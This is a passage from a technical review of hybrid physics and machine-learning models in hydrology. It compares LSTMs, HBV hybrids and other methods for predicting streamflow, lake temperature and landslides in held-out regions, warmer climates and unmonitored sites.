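An earlier conference abstract by the same pair, *Performance evaluation of coupled conceptual and machine-learning frameworks for streamflow prediction* (Lee and Kim, 2025), supports that reading. The medians for the same basins were 0.66 for the LSTM and 0.59 for both the hybrid and HBV. The final paper is the better source for the ranking, but the LSTM came first on either measure. The version of the hybrid may also matter. Poudel and Steinschneider's hybrid scored 0.09 higher in held-out basins with 16 copies of HBV than with one, so a weak hybrid in one study doesn't rule out a strong one in another.

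Lee and Kim did not hold out whole regions in either of their comparisons. Their tests are closest to the held-out-basin tests, in which Feng's team also found that the LSTM matched or slightly outperformed the hybrid with one of their two datasets. The two groups therefore disagree less than their rankings suggest, but in these comparisons no group outside Shen's has confirmed the hybrid's lead in held-out regions.

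### A warmer period in Central Europe

*Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* (Bohl, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a warmer climate rather than a new region. The study used 918 basins with little human influence in southern Germany, Austria, Switzerland and eastern France, and trained on data from 1960–1990. It tested on the same years, on 2000–2023, which was 1.4°C warmer at the median basin, and on each basin's five warmest years, which were 2.0°C warmer. The basins were split at random into five groups so that every test was on basins outside the training set. The tests in warmer periods therefore combine a new basin with a warmer climate, but most test basins had neighbours in the training set.

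The LSTM had the highest median NSE in every period, between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.68 to 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.53 to 0.56 for HBV with parameters borrowed from the ten most similar basins. On KGE, the LSTM's lead over the hybrid shrank in the warmer periods. The LSTM scored 0.76 and the hybrid 0.72 in the training years, the scores were 0.71 and 0.70 in the warmer period, and both models scored 0.69 in the five warmest years. The differences in the warmer period and the five warmest years were not statistically significant.

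Bohl's team also compared changes in average flow. Between the cold and the warm period, flow at the median basin fell by 4.6%, while the LSTM predicted a fall of 8.5%, the hybrid 7.6% and HBV 5.0%. In the five warmest years the observed fall was 9.4%, against 12.6% for the LSTM and 10.1% for the hybrid. Both the LSTM and the hybrid overestimated the decline, the hybrid by less, and HBV came closest over the longer period. All the models underestimated flood peaks. In the training years the LSTM underestimated them by 8% and the hybrid by 12%, but in the five warmest years the LSTM's error was larger, at 14% compared with the hybrid's 11%.

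Bohl's team ran the hybrid separately for 1960–1990 and 2000–2023, so that the network could set new values for the "fixed" parameters from the warmer weather. The five warmest years fall within the second period and used the same values as the rest of it. The hybrid's steadiness therefore comes from the network as well as the equations. The network could also set these parameters in a region without gauges, since it needs only weather and attributes.

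### The best score and the smallest loss

The title of Bohl's paper says that hybrids generalise better, while its abstract says that the LSTM is the most accurate model overall. Both are correct, because Bohl's team define generalisability as the change in accuracy between a period like the training data and a different one. A reader who takes "generalises better" to mean "predicts better" could choose a less accurate model.

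| Change | Model | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim: gauged basins to ungauged basins | LSTM | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| | Hybrid | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| | HBV | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Bohl and colleagues: cold period to warm period | LSTM | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| | Hybrid | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| | HBV | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Feng and colleagues: held-out basins to held-out regions, Daymet | LSTM | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
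| | Hybrid | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

The LSTM's score fell the most in all three comparisons. After the change, it was still the best in the first two and was the worst in the third. For anyone who needs flow predictions in a particular region, the "after" column matters more than the size of the drop, because a model can have a small drop and still predict poorly. In Lee and Kim's test, HBV's score fell by only 0.07 but ended 0.07 below the LSTM's.

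A small drop in score when the climate warms can be a sign of a poor fit. Bohl's team also calibrated HBV separately at each basin, using that basin's own flow records. This version scored 0.75 in the training years, compared with 0.60 for HBV with borrowed parameters, but its score fell by 0.05 to 0.06 when the climate warmed, about as much as the LSTM's. The two versions used the same equations but differed in how closely their parameters fitted the old data, so physical equations alone don't guarantee a small drop.

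Loss is still worth measuring because it shows how the comparison between the two models changes as the target region becomes less like the training data. In the global study, the LSTM led the hybrid by 0.05 in basins used for training and by 0.03 in held-out basins, but trailed it by 0.06 when Europe was left out. The point at which the hybrid overtakes the LSTM will vary with the climate, the rainfall data and the number of training basins. A modeller can look for it by holding out progressively larger or more distant areas, plotting the gap between the models, and judging where the target region falls on that scale. If the target lies beyond the most distant area tested, the modeller can rely only on the trend in the gap.

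In snowy mountains the gap may not close at all. Bohl's team found that where more than 30% of precipitation fell as snow, all the models lost about the same amount of accuracy in the warmer periods, and the LSTM remained the most accurate throughout. In the Swiss and Austrian basins, the hybrid's snowpack held 24% less water than reference snow maps showed in the training years, and 33% less in the warmest years. One likely cause is that snow gauges miss part of the snowfall, and HBV's simple melting rule may be another. Modellers who calibrate HBV at a single site often multiply the recorded snowfall by a correction factor, but Bohl's team left it out because it is hard to transfer to a basin without flow records. They suggest correcting the precipitation data before using them in the model.

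## When the network works around the physics

Letting a hybrid model's parameters change daily improved its predictions in held-out regions of the United States but worsened them in South America. The added flexibility also lets the network work around the process model. The equations still hold every day, but the network can set the parameters so that a water store has no effect, or so that the model imitates a process its equations leave out. Such a model conserves water and can still behave much like an LSTM without physics.

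### One store with a changing outflow rate

Take a process model with a single store and no evaporation. Each day the precipitation P joins the water S already in the store, and then a share k of the total flows to the river:

Q = k(S + P).

Suppose k can take any value from 0.002 to 1, the range that *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses for a model of this kind. The store starts with 100 mm of water, and 10, 0, 30 and 0 mm of rain fall on four successive days. The table gives the river's flow in mm for three values of k.

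| Value of k on the four days | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Left in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 throughout | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 116.7 |
| 0.091, 0.002, 0.231, 0.002 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 30.0 | 0.2 | 99.6 |
| 0.009, 0.009, 0.007, 0.299 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 96.0 |

With a fixed k, the store smooths the rain into a steady flow. In the second row, k rises on wet days and drops on dry ones, so the rain passes straight through and the store stays near 100 mm. The third row shows the river in a cold basin where precipitation fell as snow and melted on day 4. The model has no snow store, but a network that takes temperature as an input can hold water back in the cold and release it in a thaw.

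Each row accounts for the same 140 mm, so all three would pass a water-balance check. On any day the network can set the flow anywhere from 0.2% to 100% of the water in the store. Only the long-term balance still constrains it, because the store cannot release water it never received.

The network learns the rule for setting k from the training region. A network trained on snowy basins might learn to raise k every spring, and the equation would not prevent it from doing the same in a region without snow.

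### A structure that makes no sense

*To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the process model's structure matters by coupling an LSTM to three structures and letting the LSTM set every parameter daily. The first structure resembles HBV, with stores for snow, soil, fast flow, slower flow and groundwater. The second is a single store. The third is a deliberately unrealistic structure in which rain enters the groundwater first, then moves through the slower-flow store into the soil, and from there reaches the river.

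The team trained the models on British basins and calculated these median NSE scores from later years at 669 of the same basins.

| Structure | Fixed parameters, fitted to each basin | Daily parameters from an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsensical | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (plain LSTM) | | 0.87 |

The single store went from far behind the realistic structure to slightly ahead of it. The nonsensical structure improved the most, and with daily parameters it beat the realistic model with fixed parameters in 60% of basins. It still finished 0.07 behind the plain LSTM, so the structure mattered. Training pushed the nonsensical structure's outflow parameters to the edge of their allowed range to shorten the delay in its first two stores, and a wider range might have raised its score further.

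The water balance was still a constraint. The realistic hybrid had an NSE below zero in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the LSTM, and 37 of those 44 were also among the basins where the realistic model on its own performed worst. Acuña Espinoza's team suspect the cause is errors in the weather records, which a model that conserves water cannot correct.

They also doubt that a more complex process model would solve the problem. A store with a daily k keeps a share 1 − k of its water, much as an LSTM's memory cell keeps a share of its contents that the network sets at each step. A process model with many such stores would therefore be close to an LSTM.

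These results show that a network can compensate for a bad structure, but not that it overrides a good one. In the realistic hybrid, the water in the soil store had a median correlation of 0.96 with the soil water in the same model with fixed parameters. At one basin the parameters followed the seasons, letting less water out of the soil during dry periods, which is plausible. At another, where daily parameters raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, most of the parameters jumped around from day to day, which the team attribute to deficiencies in the model's structure.

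### Floods larger than any in training

Physics ought to help predict extreme floods, because the network has no examples to learn from. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) trained models on 531 CAMELS basins, using only years in which the river stayed below its five-year flood, the flow it exceeds about once in five years. They tested the models on the years with larger floods. Their hybrid was the version with 16 copies of HBV in which only β and γ, the exponents for runoff and evaporation, change daily.

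Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV fitted to each basin. For floods beyond the 25-year level, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equal. The hybrid had the lower error in seven comparisons and the LSTM in three, but the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs with different starting weights. For the largest floods, every model's error was close to 60%.

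The models failed for different reasons. An LSTM's last step is a weighted sum of numbers between −1 and 1, so once training has fixed the weights, the flow it can predict has an upper limit, which here was 83.9 mm a day. Seven of the ten basins with the largest errors in a Pacific Northwest cluster had floods above that limit. The hybrid has no such limit and did better there. But β reached the end of its allowed range during intense storms, and HBV has no path that takes rain quickly to the river. In some floods the recorded rain was less than the flow, which a model that conserves water cannot reproduce unless stored snow makes up the difference.

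Leaving large floods out of training lowered the LSTM's ceiling below what it would be in practice. Acuña Espinoza's team found no strong evidence that either model extrapolates better overall, but they consider the ceiling a defect for anyone designing structures to withstand a 1,000-year flood.

### Measuring how much the network has to adjust

The score can't reveal a workaround, so Álvarez Chaves's team uses entropy to look for one. Entropy describes how spread out a set of values is. If p(x) is the probability density of a value x, the entropy is the average of −ln p(x).

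Lower entropy means a steadier parameter. A parameter that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 has a density of 1 and an entropy of 0. If its values are spread evenly over a band 0.1 wide, the density is 10 and the entropy is −2.3. In a band 0.01 wide the entropy is −4.6, and a constant parameter has an entropy of minus infinity. If the process model describes the basin perfectly, the parameters do not need to vary.

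Parameter entropy doesn't work for comparing models with different numbers of parameters. Entropies of independent parameters add up, so one extra parameter that hardly moves can lower the total by 4.6 without improving anything. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output each day, and give every LSTM the same number of them. They compare the LSTM inside each hybrid with a plain LSTM of the same size that predicts flow directly. If the hybrid's LSTM has lower entropy, they conclude that the process model has made the task easier, and if it has higher entropy, that the process model has made it harder.

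The first test used artificial rivers. A model with a single water store calculated their flow from British weather records, with an outflow of S^1.2/24, where S is the amount of water in the store. Several hybrid models then learned to reproduce that flow.

- **The correct equations.** The LSTM kept the parameters almost constant and recovered their true values. Its entropy was below the plain LSTM's.
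- **The correct equations with an unnecessary threshold.** The LSTM set the threshold to zero and recovered the other values. The entropy was again below the plain LSTM's.
- **One or two stores with the wrong outflow equation.** The outflow parameters swung up and down with the flow, and the entropy was above the plain LSTM's.

All the models fitted the flow almost perfectly, whether their equations were right or wrong, so the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) did not show which equations were right. However, the artificial data contained no measurement errors, which makes this an easier test than a real river.

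The team then applied the measure to the three structures from 2024 on 671 British basins. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of them. All three structures made the task easier in only 11 basins, and the realistic one had the lowest entropy in 8. The plain LSTM also had the highest median NSE, so both measures suggest that the physics usually didn't help in these basins.

The ranking among the hybrids is harder to interpret, because the nonsensical structure had the lowest median entropy of the three. One basin shows why this happened. That structure's soil store spills any water above its capacity, and the LSTM made the capacity follow the store's contents from day to day. If both are 80 mm, 20 mm of incoming water spills straight to the river. The LSTM also kept the groundwater store nearly level. With both changes, the model worked like a single store with a short delay. Low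 entropy can therefore mean either that a structure is right or that it is easy to bypass. At the same basin, the LSTM hardly used the realistic structure's groundwater store either, and this could not be seen in the predicted flow.

Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang raised this problem in their joint published review of *When physics gets in the way*. They doubted that low entropy shows that a process model is faithful, because many parameter combinations give the same flow and the LSTM may just have found a convenient one. In the revised paper, the team accept that low entropy is not enough and that modellers must also inspect the parameters and stores. They still treat high entropy as a clear sign that the equations don't suit the basin.

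The referees also objected to judging physics only by how much it helps an LSTM predict flow. Hydrologists usually combine the two to improve the process model, and many value its estimates of evaporation or soil moisture even if flow predictions don't improve. The team agree that such uses may justify a hybrid, provided its equations still work as intended. The referees' question about network size remains open because the team compared only LSTMs of equal size within each experiment.

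These British tests all used later years at basins in the training set, where the LSTM had long flow records to learn from. They therefore don't contradict the hybrid's lead in held-out regions, where the LSTM has no such records. Physics that adds nothing at the training basins could still limit errors in those regions.

### Fixed parameters and familiar basins

A modeller can give each basin one fixed set of parameters so that the network cannot work around the physics by changing them over time. Poudel and Steinschneider's comparison suggests that this does little harm to predictions when the hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV. Even in the 20 basins where their LSTM's parameters varied most, updating the parameters gave slightly worse predictions at held-out basins than keeping one set. They suspect that much of the variation reflects equifinality rather than real changes in the basin. They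 did not test parameters that change every day, as those of the British hybrids could.

Even with fixed parameters, the network can still fit the training data without learning how basins work, by recognising each basin and assigning whatever parameters suit its past flows. Poudel and Steinschneider tested this by replacing the 30 attributes with either latitude and longitude alone or attributes shuffled between basins, so that a desert basin might have the description of a wet forest. These are the median NSE scores with 16 copies of HBV.

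| Inputs describing the basin | Plain network, other years | LSTM, other years | Plain network, held-out basins | LSTM, held-out basins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 real attributes | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Latitude and longitude | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

At basins seen in training, the shuffled attributes did almost as well as the real ones, so the network, like a plain LSTM, mainly needed a way to tell basins apart. Two coordinates did worse there, perhaps because they make basins harder to tell apart. At held-out basins, the coordinates did as well as all 30 attributes. The 106 held-out basins were a random fifth of the total, so most of them probably had neighbours in the training set, and the network could give them parameters similar to their neighbours'.

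*Testing the Temporal and Spatial Transferability of a Water Balance Model*, a March 2026 preprint by Degenne, Bourgin and colleagues, seems to point the other way. It uses a much simpler hybrid to predict yearly flow in 3,044 basins in eight countries. A standard formula estimates a basin's long-term average flow from its average rain and potential evaporation, and a network supplies a correction factor for that average and three coefficients for how flow responds to unusual years. For example, with 1,000 mm of rain and 600 mm of potential evaporation, the formula gives 456 mm of flow, which a correction factor of 0.9 lowers to 410 mm. In a year with 100 mm of extra rain, a rain coefficient of 0.6 adds 60 mm, so the prediction is 470 mm, other things being equal.

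All four parameters stay constant over time. When Degenne's team replaced the 26 real descriptors with random numbers, scores fell only slightly for other periods at the same basins. They fell a lot at held-out basins, where the parameters also shrank towards a single average set. The team conclude that the network uses the descriptors to identify basins when predicting other periods, but relies on their physical content when predicting new basins. Even with real descriptors, the correction factor transferred poorly, while the responses to unusual years transferred well.

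Both conclusions can be right, because the experiments agree where they overlap. In both, meaningless descriptors reduce accuracy a little when the network predicts new periods and a lot when it predicts new places. Real descriptors also carry information about location, because climate, rock and soil vary gradually across a map, and a combination such as 30% clay, heavy snow and high elevation may occur in only a few mountain ranges. Random numbers remove both that information and the descriptors' physical meaning, so the preprint's test can't show which one the network needed. The coordinate test separates them, and it suggests that location was enough for the American basins.

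In a new region, however, the coordinates lie outside the training range and give the network nothing useful, whereas the clay content may well fall within it. Neither study held out a whole region. An experiment that did could compare networks given real attributes, only coordinates and no attributes. If the network with real attributes performed clearly better than the other two, that would be good evidence that it had learned something about how basins work.

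### How to detect a workaround

Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, call it "risky at best" to claim that a hybrid is interpretable because of the equations its modeller prescribed. A modeller can run three checks before making that claim:

1. Replace the process model with a single store, train again, and compare the scores on held-out regions. If they match, the detailed equations are not the source of the hybrid's accuracy.
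2. Plot the parameters and stores in the target region, which needs no flow records. Warning signs include a store that stays level through storms, a capacity that follows the store's contents, and a parameter that stays at its limit.
3. Set each daily parameter to its average for the basin and rerun the model without retraining. If the predicted flow changes a lot, it depends on the daily adjustments.

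Fixed parameters are the safer starting point for a region without labels. A modeller can let one parameter vary if there is a physical reason, such as plants drawing more water in summer, and if doing so improves the scores in held-out regions. But even one varying parameter can absorb errors from the rest of the model. When Álvarez Chaves's team let only β vary in the realistic British model, it scored slightly higher than the fixed version, but the LSTM's entropy was higher than with all eight parameters free. They take this to mean that the LSTM was correcting the whole model through β, which would then no longer describe the soil.

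Narrower parameter ranges also help. In the one-store example, the store held 130 mm on day 3, and the network could set the release anywhere from 0.3 to 130 mm. If k had to stay between 0.03 and 0.07, the release could only be 3.9 to 9.1 mm. The model would then have a large error for a basin that shed 30 mm that day, and the modeller would know that the model needs a fast path to the river.

### The limits of checking other variables

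Modellers often defend a hybrid by comparing its soil moisture or evaporation with data it never trained on. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues made this comparison in a 2024 study, using soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of land conditions. The median correlation was 0.86 for the realistic hybrid, 0.85 for the nonsensical structure and 0.82 for the single store, so the realistic hybrid's high score is weak evidence for its equations. The realistic model with fixed parameters also scored 0.86, so the LSTM had not improved its soil moisture by this measure.

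Wrong structures pass the correlation test, and crude models can match satellite evaporation, because the timing comes largely from the weather inputs, which every version of the model receives. Correlation also ignores amounts, so a water store that swings between 10 and 20 mm can correlate perfectly with one that swings between 100 and 200 mm.

The check is more useful if a modeller also runs it on the single-store hybrid and counts only the improvement over that baseline. Subtracting the average for each time of year makes the test harder, because it removes the seasonal cycle that all the models reproduce. Comparing amounts can also expose errors that correlation misses, as it did for the hybrid's snowpack in the Alps. Even a good match is limited evidence, because ERA5-Land is partly model output and its errors may be largest in regions with few measurements.

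## Learning from simulations and from other regions' data

A physical constraint rules out some of the functions a network could learn. A modeller can also narrow the choice with extra examples from a physical model's output or from other labelled regions. The examples help most when they include cases the training region lacks, such as a dry basin on high ground.

### What a rough simulator adds

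In the runoff example, the model Q = aP + bh fitted the three training basins exactly. But when training started from zero weights, it predicted 1.2 units of runoff at the dry, high basin instead of the true 0.5.

Suppose a modeller has a crude simulator that turns 40% of rain into runoff everywhere, when the true share is 50%. They run it for basins with many combinations of rain and height and train the model on the results. This pretraining ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0, because height has no effect in the simulator. Fine-tuning on the three real basins then starts from those weights and ends at a = 0.48 and b = 0.04. The model fits the real basins exactly and predicts 0.64 at the dry, high basin.

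The fine-tuned network's prediction of 0.64 is much better than 1.2, even though the simulator was wrong everywhere. But the simulator alone predicts 0.4, which is slightly closer to the truth. Fine-tuning on labels from the training region brought back a little of the spurious link between height and runoff. A modeller with no labels in the target region should therefore compare the fine-tuned network with the simulator on held-out regions.

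### Lake temperature from 16 measurements

In *Physics Guided RNNs for Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018), Jia, Willard and colleagues proposed pretraining on simulations for lakes, where measurements are scarce. Fewer than 5% of the lakes that the US Geological Survey studies have ten or more days of temperature readings. In *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020), the same team tested the method in detail on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. It has thousands of readings, so they could hide most of them and see how the error grew.

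1. They ran the General Lake Model, a process model of how a lake warms, cools and mixes, with default settings and Mendota's weather. It calculated the temperature at every half metre of depth for every day from 1980 to 2014, more than 600,000 values.
2. They trained an LSTM to reproduce those values from the weather and the depth.
3. They continued training on real measurements and tested the network on 5,121 others from a separate period, 1991 to 2003.

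They also penalised the network when the change in the lake's heat did not match the heat entering and leaving it. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) in °C.

| Real measurements used | Lake model, calibrated on them | LSTM | LSTM with energy penalty | Pretrained LSTM with energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | | | 2.46 |
| 16 | 2.62 | 4.62 | 4.11 | 2.06 |
| About 160 | 2.42 | 2.31 | 2.15 | 1.59 |
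| About 1,600 | 2.32 | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| 8,037 | 1.84 | 1.49 | 1.47 | 1.38 |

With 16 measurements, the penalty lowered the LSTM's error by 0.5°C and pretraining lowered it by a further 2°C. With all 8,037 measurements, the reductions were 0.02°C and 0.09°C. Pretraining probably helped more because the penalty covers only the total heat in the lake, while the simulations also reflect how far sunlight reaches and when the layers mix.

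The figure for 16 measurements is probably optimistic for a new lake. Jia's team drew the measurements at random from 23 years of records, so they covered different seasons and depths. A single visit to a new lake might also yield 16 readings, but all from the same day.

Before training on any real measurements, the pretrained network was more accurate than the lake model whose simulations it had learned from. Jia's team found that the lake model simulates temperature swings in deep water that don't occur in Lake Mendota, and the network learned smoother temperatures. A modeller can't count on this elsewhere, because a network trained only on simulations will usually be about as good as the simulator.

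### When the simulator is wrong

The team also pretrained the network on simulations of lakes that differed from Mendota in shape or climate. These are the errors in °C after fine-tuning on Mendota's own measurements.

| Simulations used for pretraining | No measurements | 16 | About 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendota, default settings | 2.46 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| Barrel-shaped lake | 3.24 | 2.06 | 1.62 |
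| Lake shaped like a martini glass | 5.34 | 3.03 | 2.22 |
| Lake with Florida weather | 9.11 | 2.60 | 1.76 |
| None (energy penalty only) | | 4.11 | 2.15 |

Sixteen measurements were enough to correct all of the error from the barrel shape and most of that from Florida's weather. The martini shape was harder to correct. Pretraining with it still helped when there were 16 measurements, but with 160 the network did no better than one without pretraining. Without any measurements, the error ranged from 2.5°C to 9.1°C depending on the simulator's settings, so those settings matter most where there are no measurements to check them against.

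*Process-guided deep learning predictions of lake water temperature* (2019) extended the comparison to 68 lakes. The median error was 1.65°C for the pretrained network with the energy penalty, 1.78°C for the plain network and 2.03°C for the lake model. In two lakes examined closely, the combined method performed best only when the simulations varied more than the training period did. The runoff example suggests the same, since the simulator helped there by including basins without labels. A modeller can get that variety by running the simulator with hotter, colder or wetter weather than the records contain.

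### Borrowing a model from a similar lake

These lakes all had some measurements of their own. Willard, Read and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Water Temperature Dynamics of Unmonitored Lakes with Meta Transfer Learning*, treated 305 lakes in the upper Midwest as if they had no measurements. They trained a separate network for each of 145 other lakes, using pretraining and the energy penalty, and then had to choose which network to use for each unmeasured lake.

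To learn what makes a good match, they tested each of the 145 networks on the other 144 lakes and recorded the 20,880 errors. They trained a second model to predict these errors from how the two lakes differed in features such as depth, area and weather. The difference in maximum depth mattered most. For each unmeasured lake, they picked the network with the lowest predicted error.

The borrowed network had a median error of 2.16°C, compared with 2.52°C for the lake model with default settings. Borrowing a calibrated lake model gave 2.42°C, hardly better than the defaults. Averaging the nine networks with the lowest predicted errors lowered the median error to 1.88°C, and this average beat the default lake model in 260 of the 305 lakes. Individually, the nine had median errors between 2.15°C and 2.25°C, so averaging several reasonable matches mattered more than finding the best one.

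When a target lake had only a few measurements, networks borrowed from other lakes often beat a network trained on the lake itself. However, all the lakes are in the Midwestern United States, so this was closer to a test on held-out basins than on held-out regions. *Physics-Guided Foundation Model for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a more general version, in which a single model learns from simulations of many variables and is then fine-tuned for each lake to predict either temperature or dissolved oxygen. This model was also tested on Midwestern lakes.

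### Soft targets for landslides in Japan

A physical model can also supply training targets alongside real labels. Ozeki and Yamaguchi did this for Japanese landslides, to help in regions with no recorded landslides.

Their physical model treats the soil as three tanks that fill with rain and drain. It rates each rainy day by how unusual the rain and soil water are for that region, which requires no landslide records. The network's loss includes a term for the difference between its own probability p and the tank model's probability q:

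q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the network gives every day in a region a landslide probability of 0.01. On a very wet day without a landslide, the label alone produces a loss of about 0.01, so training on it barely changes the network. If the tank model gives that day a probability of 0.4, the extra loss term is 1.2, which pushes the network's probability up. The tank model's probabilities are soft targets because they express a degree of risk instead of a yes or no.

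Before this stage, Ozeki and Yamaguchi pretrained the network to represent landslide days in different regions similarly, and landslide days and safe days differently. Only days from different regions counted as a matching pair, so recognising the region did not help the network. They also added random noise to the representations while training the final classifier.

The test covered 22 areas, each 1 km square, with landslides from 2021 and 2022. The last column gives the share of alarms that were real when the threshold was low enough to catch 80% of landslides.

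| Model | PR-AUC, regions in training | PR-AUC, held-out regions | Real alarms, held-out regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank model alone | 0.21 | 0.21 | 8% |
| Network alone | 0.62 | 0.53 | 16% |
| Network trained to ignore which region it sees | 0.58 | 0.42 | 17% |
| Network with the tank model's output as an input | 0.61 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Full method | 0.86 | 0.72 | 60% |

The abstract reports a 50% improvement in PR-AUC in unseen regions, but the scores show a 20% improvement over the best alternative (0.72 against 0.60). The 50% seems to come from the text's comparison of precision with that of the network trained to ignore the region.

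The soft targets themselves contributed little. Without them, the PR-AUC in held-out regions stayed at 0.72 and the share of alarms that were real fell from 60% to 54%. When the team replaced the alignment across regions with a standard version that ignores regions, the scores were 0.71 and 52%. Without the random noise, they were 0.69 and 50%. The dataset has at most 253 landslides, so gaps this small could be partly due to chance.

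However, none of these tests removed the physics, because the tank model's output was still one of the network's inputs. When the network was tested without and with that input, the input made almost no difference in the training regions (a PR-AUC of 0.62 without it and 0.61 with it). In held-out regions, it raised the PR-AUC from 0.53 to 0.60 and more than doubled the share of alarms that were real. The rest of the gain, from 0.60 to 0.72, is harder to attribute. Removing any one component lowered the PR-AUC by at most 0.03, and every version kept some form of pretraining, so pretraining in general may explain much of this remaining gain.

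Ozeki and Yamaguchi chose areas with more than three landslides in two years, since a region without landslides can't be scored. The results therefore don't cover the regions the soft targets were meant for. Ozeki and colleagues tested a related design on 19 Japanese regions and also report better scores than other methods in unseen regions, but the two papers share authors.

### Why many basins are better than one

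Labels from another region can rule out models that more labels from the same region cannot. In the toy landslide model, with a score of aW + bE − 2, any weights with a + b = 4 fitted the training labels. Suppose the modeller adds labels from a region where a high, dry slope did not slide. To give this slope the same low risk as the other safe slope, the model needs b = 0 and therefore a = 4, so it relies on wetness alone.

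An LSTM trained on hundreds of basins can benefit in the same way. It learns from similar storms falling on snow, clay and sand, and a flood that would be a record in one basin may be ordinary in another. Applying a pattern that holds in only a few basins raises the loss in the others, so training weakens the pattern unless the inputs let the network tell those basins apart.

Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Better data or better architecture?*, explain why basin attributes matter mostly in new basins. Where a river has a gauge, a model can learn how the basin responds from the weather and flow records. Without flow records, it has to use the attributes in their place. The team replaced the usual CAMELS attributes with coordinates and summaries of satellite images, elevation and weather, and made a small change to the network. The median NSE at held-out basins rose to 0.726, from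 the previous best of 0.69. Larger changes to the architecture did not help more.

Soil and geology maps were left out because they rely heavily on expert judgement. Leaving them out suits a data-driven model, but the new inputs include coordinates and so may help the model less in a new region.

### Two studies from West Africa

Many West African river gauges have closed since the early 1980s. In *Large-scale streamflow regionalization in ungauged West African catchments*, Tramblay, Diop and colleagues (2026) compared an LSTM with a simple process model, GR4J, on 189 basins with little human influence. They tried setting GR4J's parameters from nearby basins, from physically similar basins, and with a random forest. The LSTM had a median KGE of 0.67 and consistently outperformed GR4J, with smaller errors in flood sizes.

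Tramblay and colleagues left out one basin at a time, so the model could still train on the other 188, including any neighbours. They also didn't test a hybrid model, which is the stronger alternative in held-out regions. Their result supports training on many basins when the target basin lies among them.

Ahouandjinou, Bossa and colleagues (2026), in *A climate similarity-based transfer learning framework using global Caravan dataset*, studied which basins to train on when local records are short. Their target was the Ouémé River in Benin, which has five gauges. They took 200 tropical basins from Caravan, a collection of river records mostly from the Americas, Europe and Australia, and ranked them by how closely their yearly rainfall and its seasonality matched the Ouémé's. They set 50 basins aside for testing and pretrained three LSTMs on the rest, using the 50 most similar basins, the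 100 most similar and all 150. They then fine-tuned only the last layer (257 weights) on the Ouémé records up to 2012 and tested on 2016–2020.

| Basins used for pretraining | Median KGE without fine-tuning | Median KGE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 most similar | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 100 most similar | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| All 150 | −1.92 | 0.70 |
| None (Ouémé records only) | | 0.65 |

The choice of basins mattered much more without local labels. Adding less similar basins made the network useless without fine-tuning, and it greatly overestimated high flows at several gauges. After fine-tuning, adding them lowered performance by only 0.05. A global pool of basins can therefore look safe in a study that fine-tunes every model and still fail in a region with no gauges.

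The evidence is thin, though. All five gauges are on one river system, and the gains varied widely, with the KGE rising from 0.54 to 0.83 at Ahlan but by only 0.01 at Domè. At Beterou, the furthest upstream, the network pretrained on 50 basins did worse than the local network, and the one pretrained on 100 did best. The team also used observed high flows at one of the gauges to set the similarity ranking, and a region without labels would not have those observations.

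The three sets differ in size as well as similarity, and the study had no randomly chosen set of 50 tropical basins to separate the two effects. Ahouandjinou and colleagues acknowledge that the network's size and training settings may explain part of the difference. They cite similar findings from China and Central Asia, including cases where a network trained on an unselected pool did worse than one trained only on local data. Even their best network underestimated the highest floods at two of the gauges, which is a serious fault in a warning system.

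The alternative is to pretrain on all available data. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) describes an LSTM pretrained on 6,375 basins and then fine-tuned on local data. The pretraining takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor. With that many basins, a modeller can rank them by similarity and test whether a smaller set does better.

### Image models and false landslides

After a storm or earthquake, rescuers need a map of the landslides. A neural network can outline them in satellite images, but the new event has no labels yet. Many researchers now start from a pretrained image model, which has learned general visual patterns from a very large number of images, and train only a small final part of it on past landslides.

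In *GeoPhysAdapter*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on 55 landslide events around the world, leaving the test event out of training each time. They scored the maps by intersection over union (IoU), the area marked as landslide in both the prediction and the true map divided by the area marked in at least one of them. The best model, Prithvi-EO-2.0, had an IoU of 0.218. The other four scored 0.09 to 0.11, including one pretrained on satellite images, so pretraining on a large image collection was not enough for reliable predictions on new events. The area Prithvi wrongly marked as landslide was more than twice the area it marked correctly.

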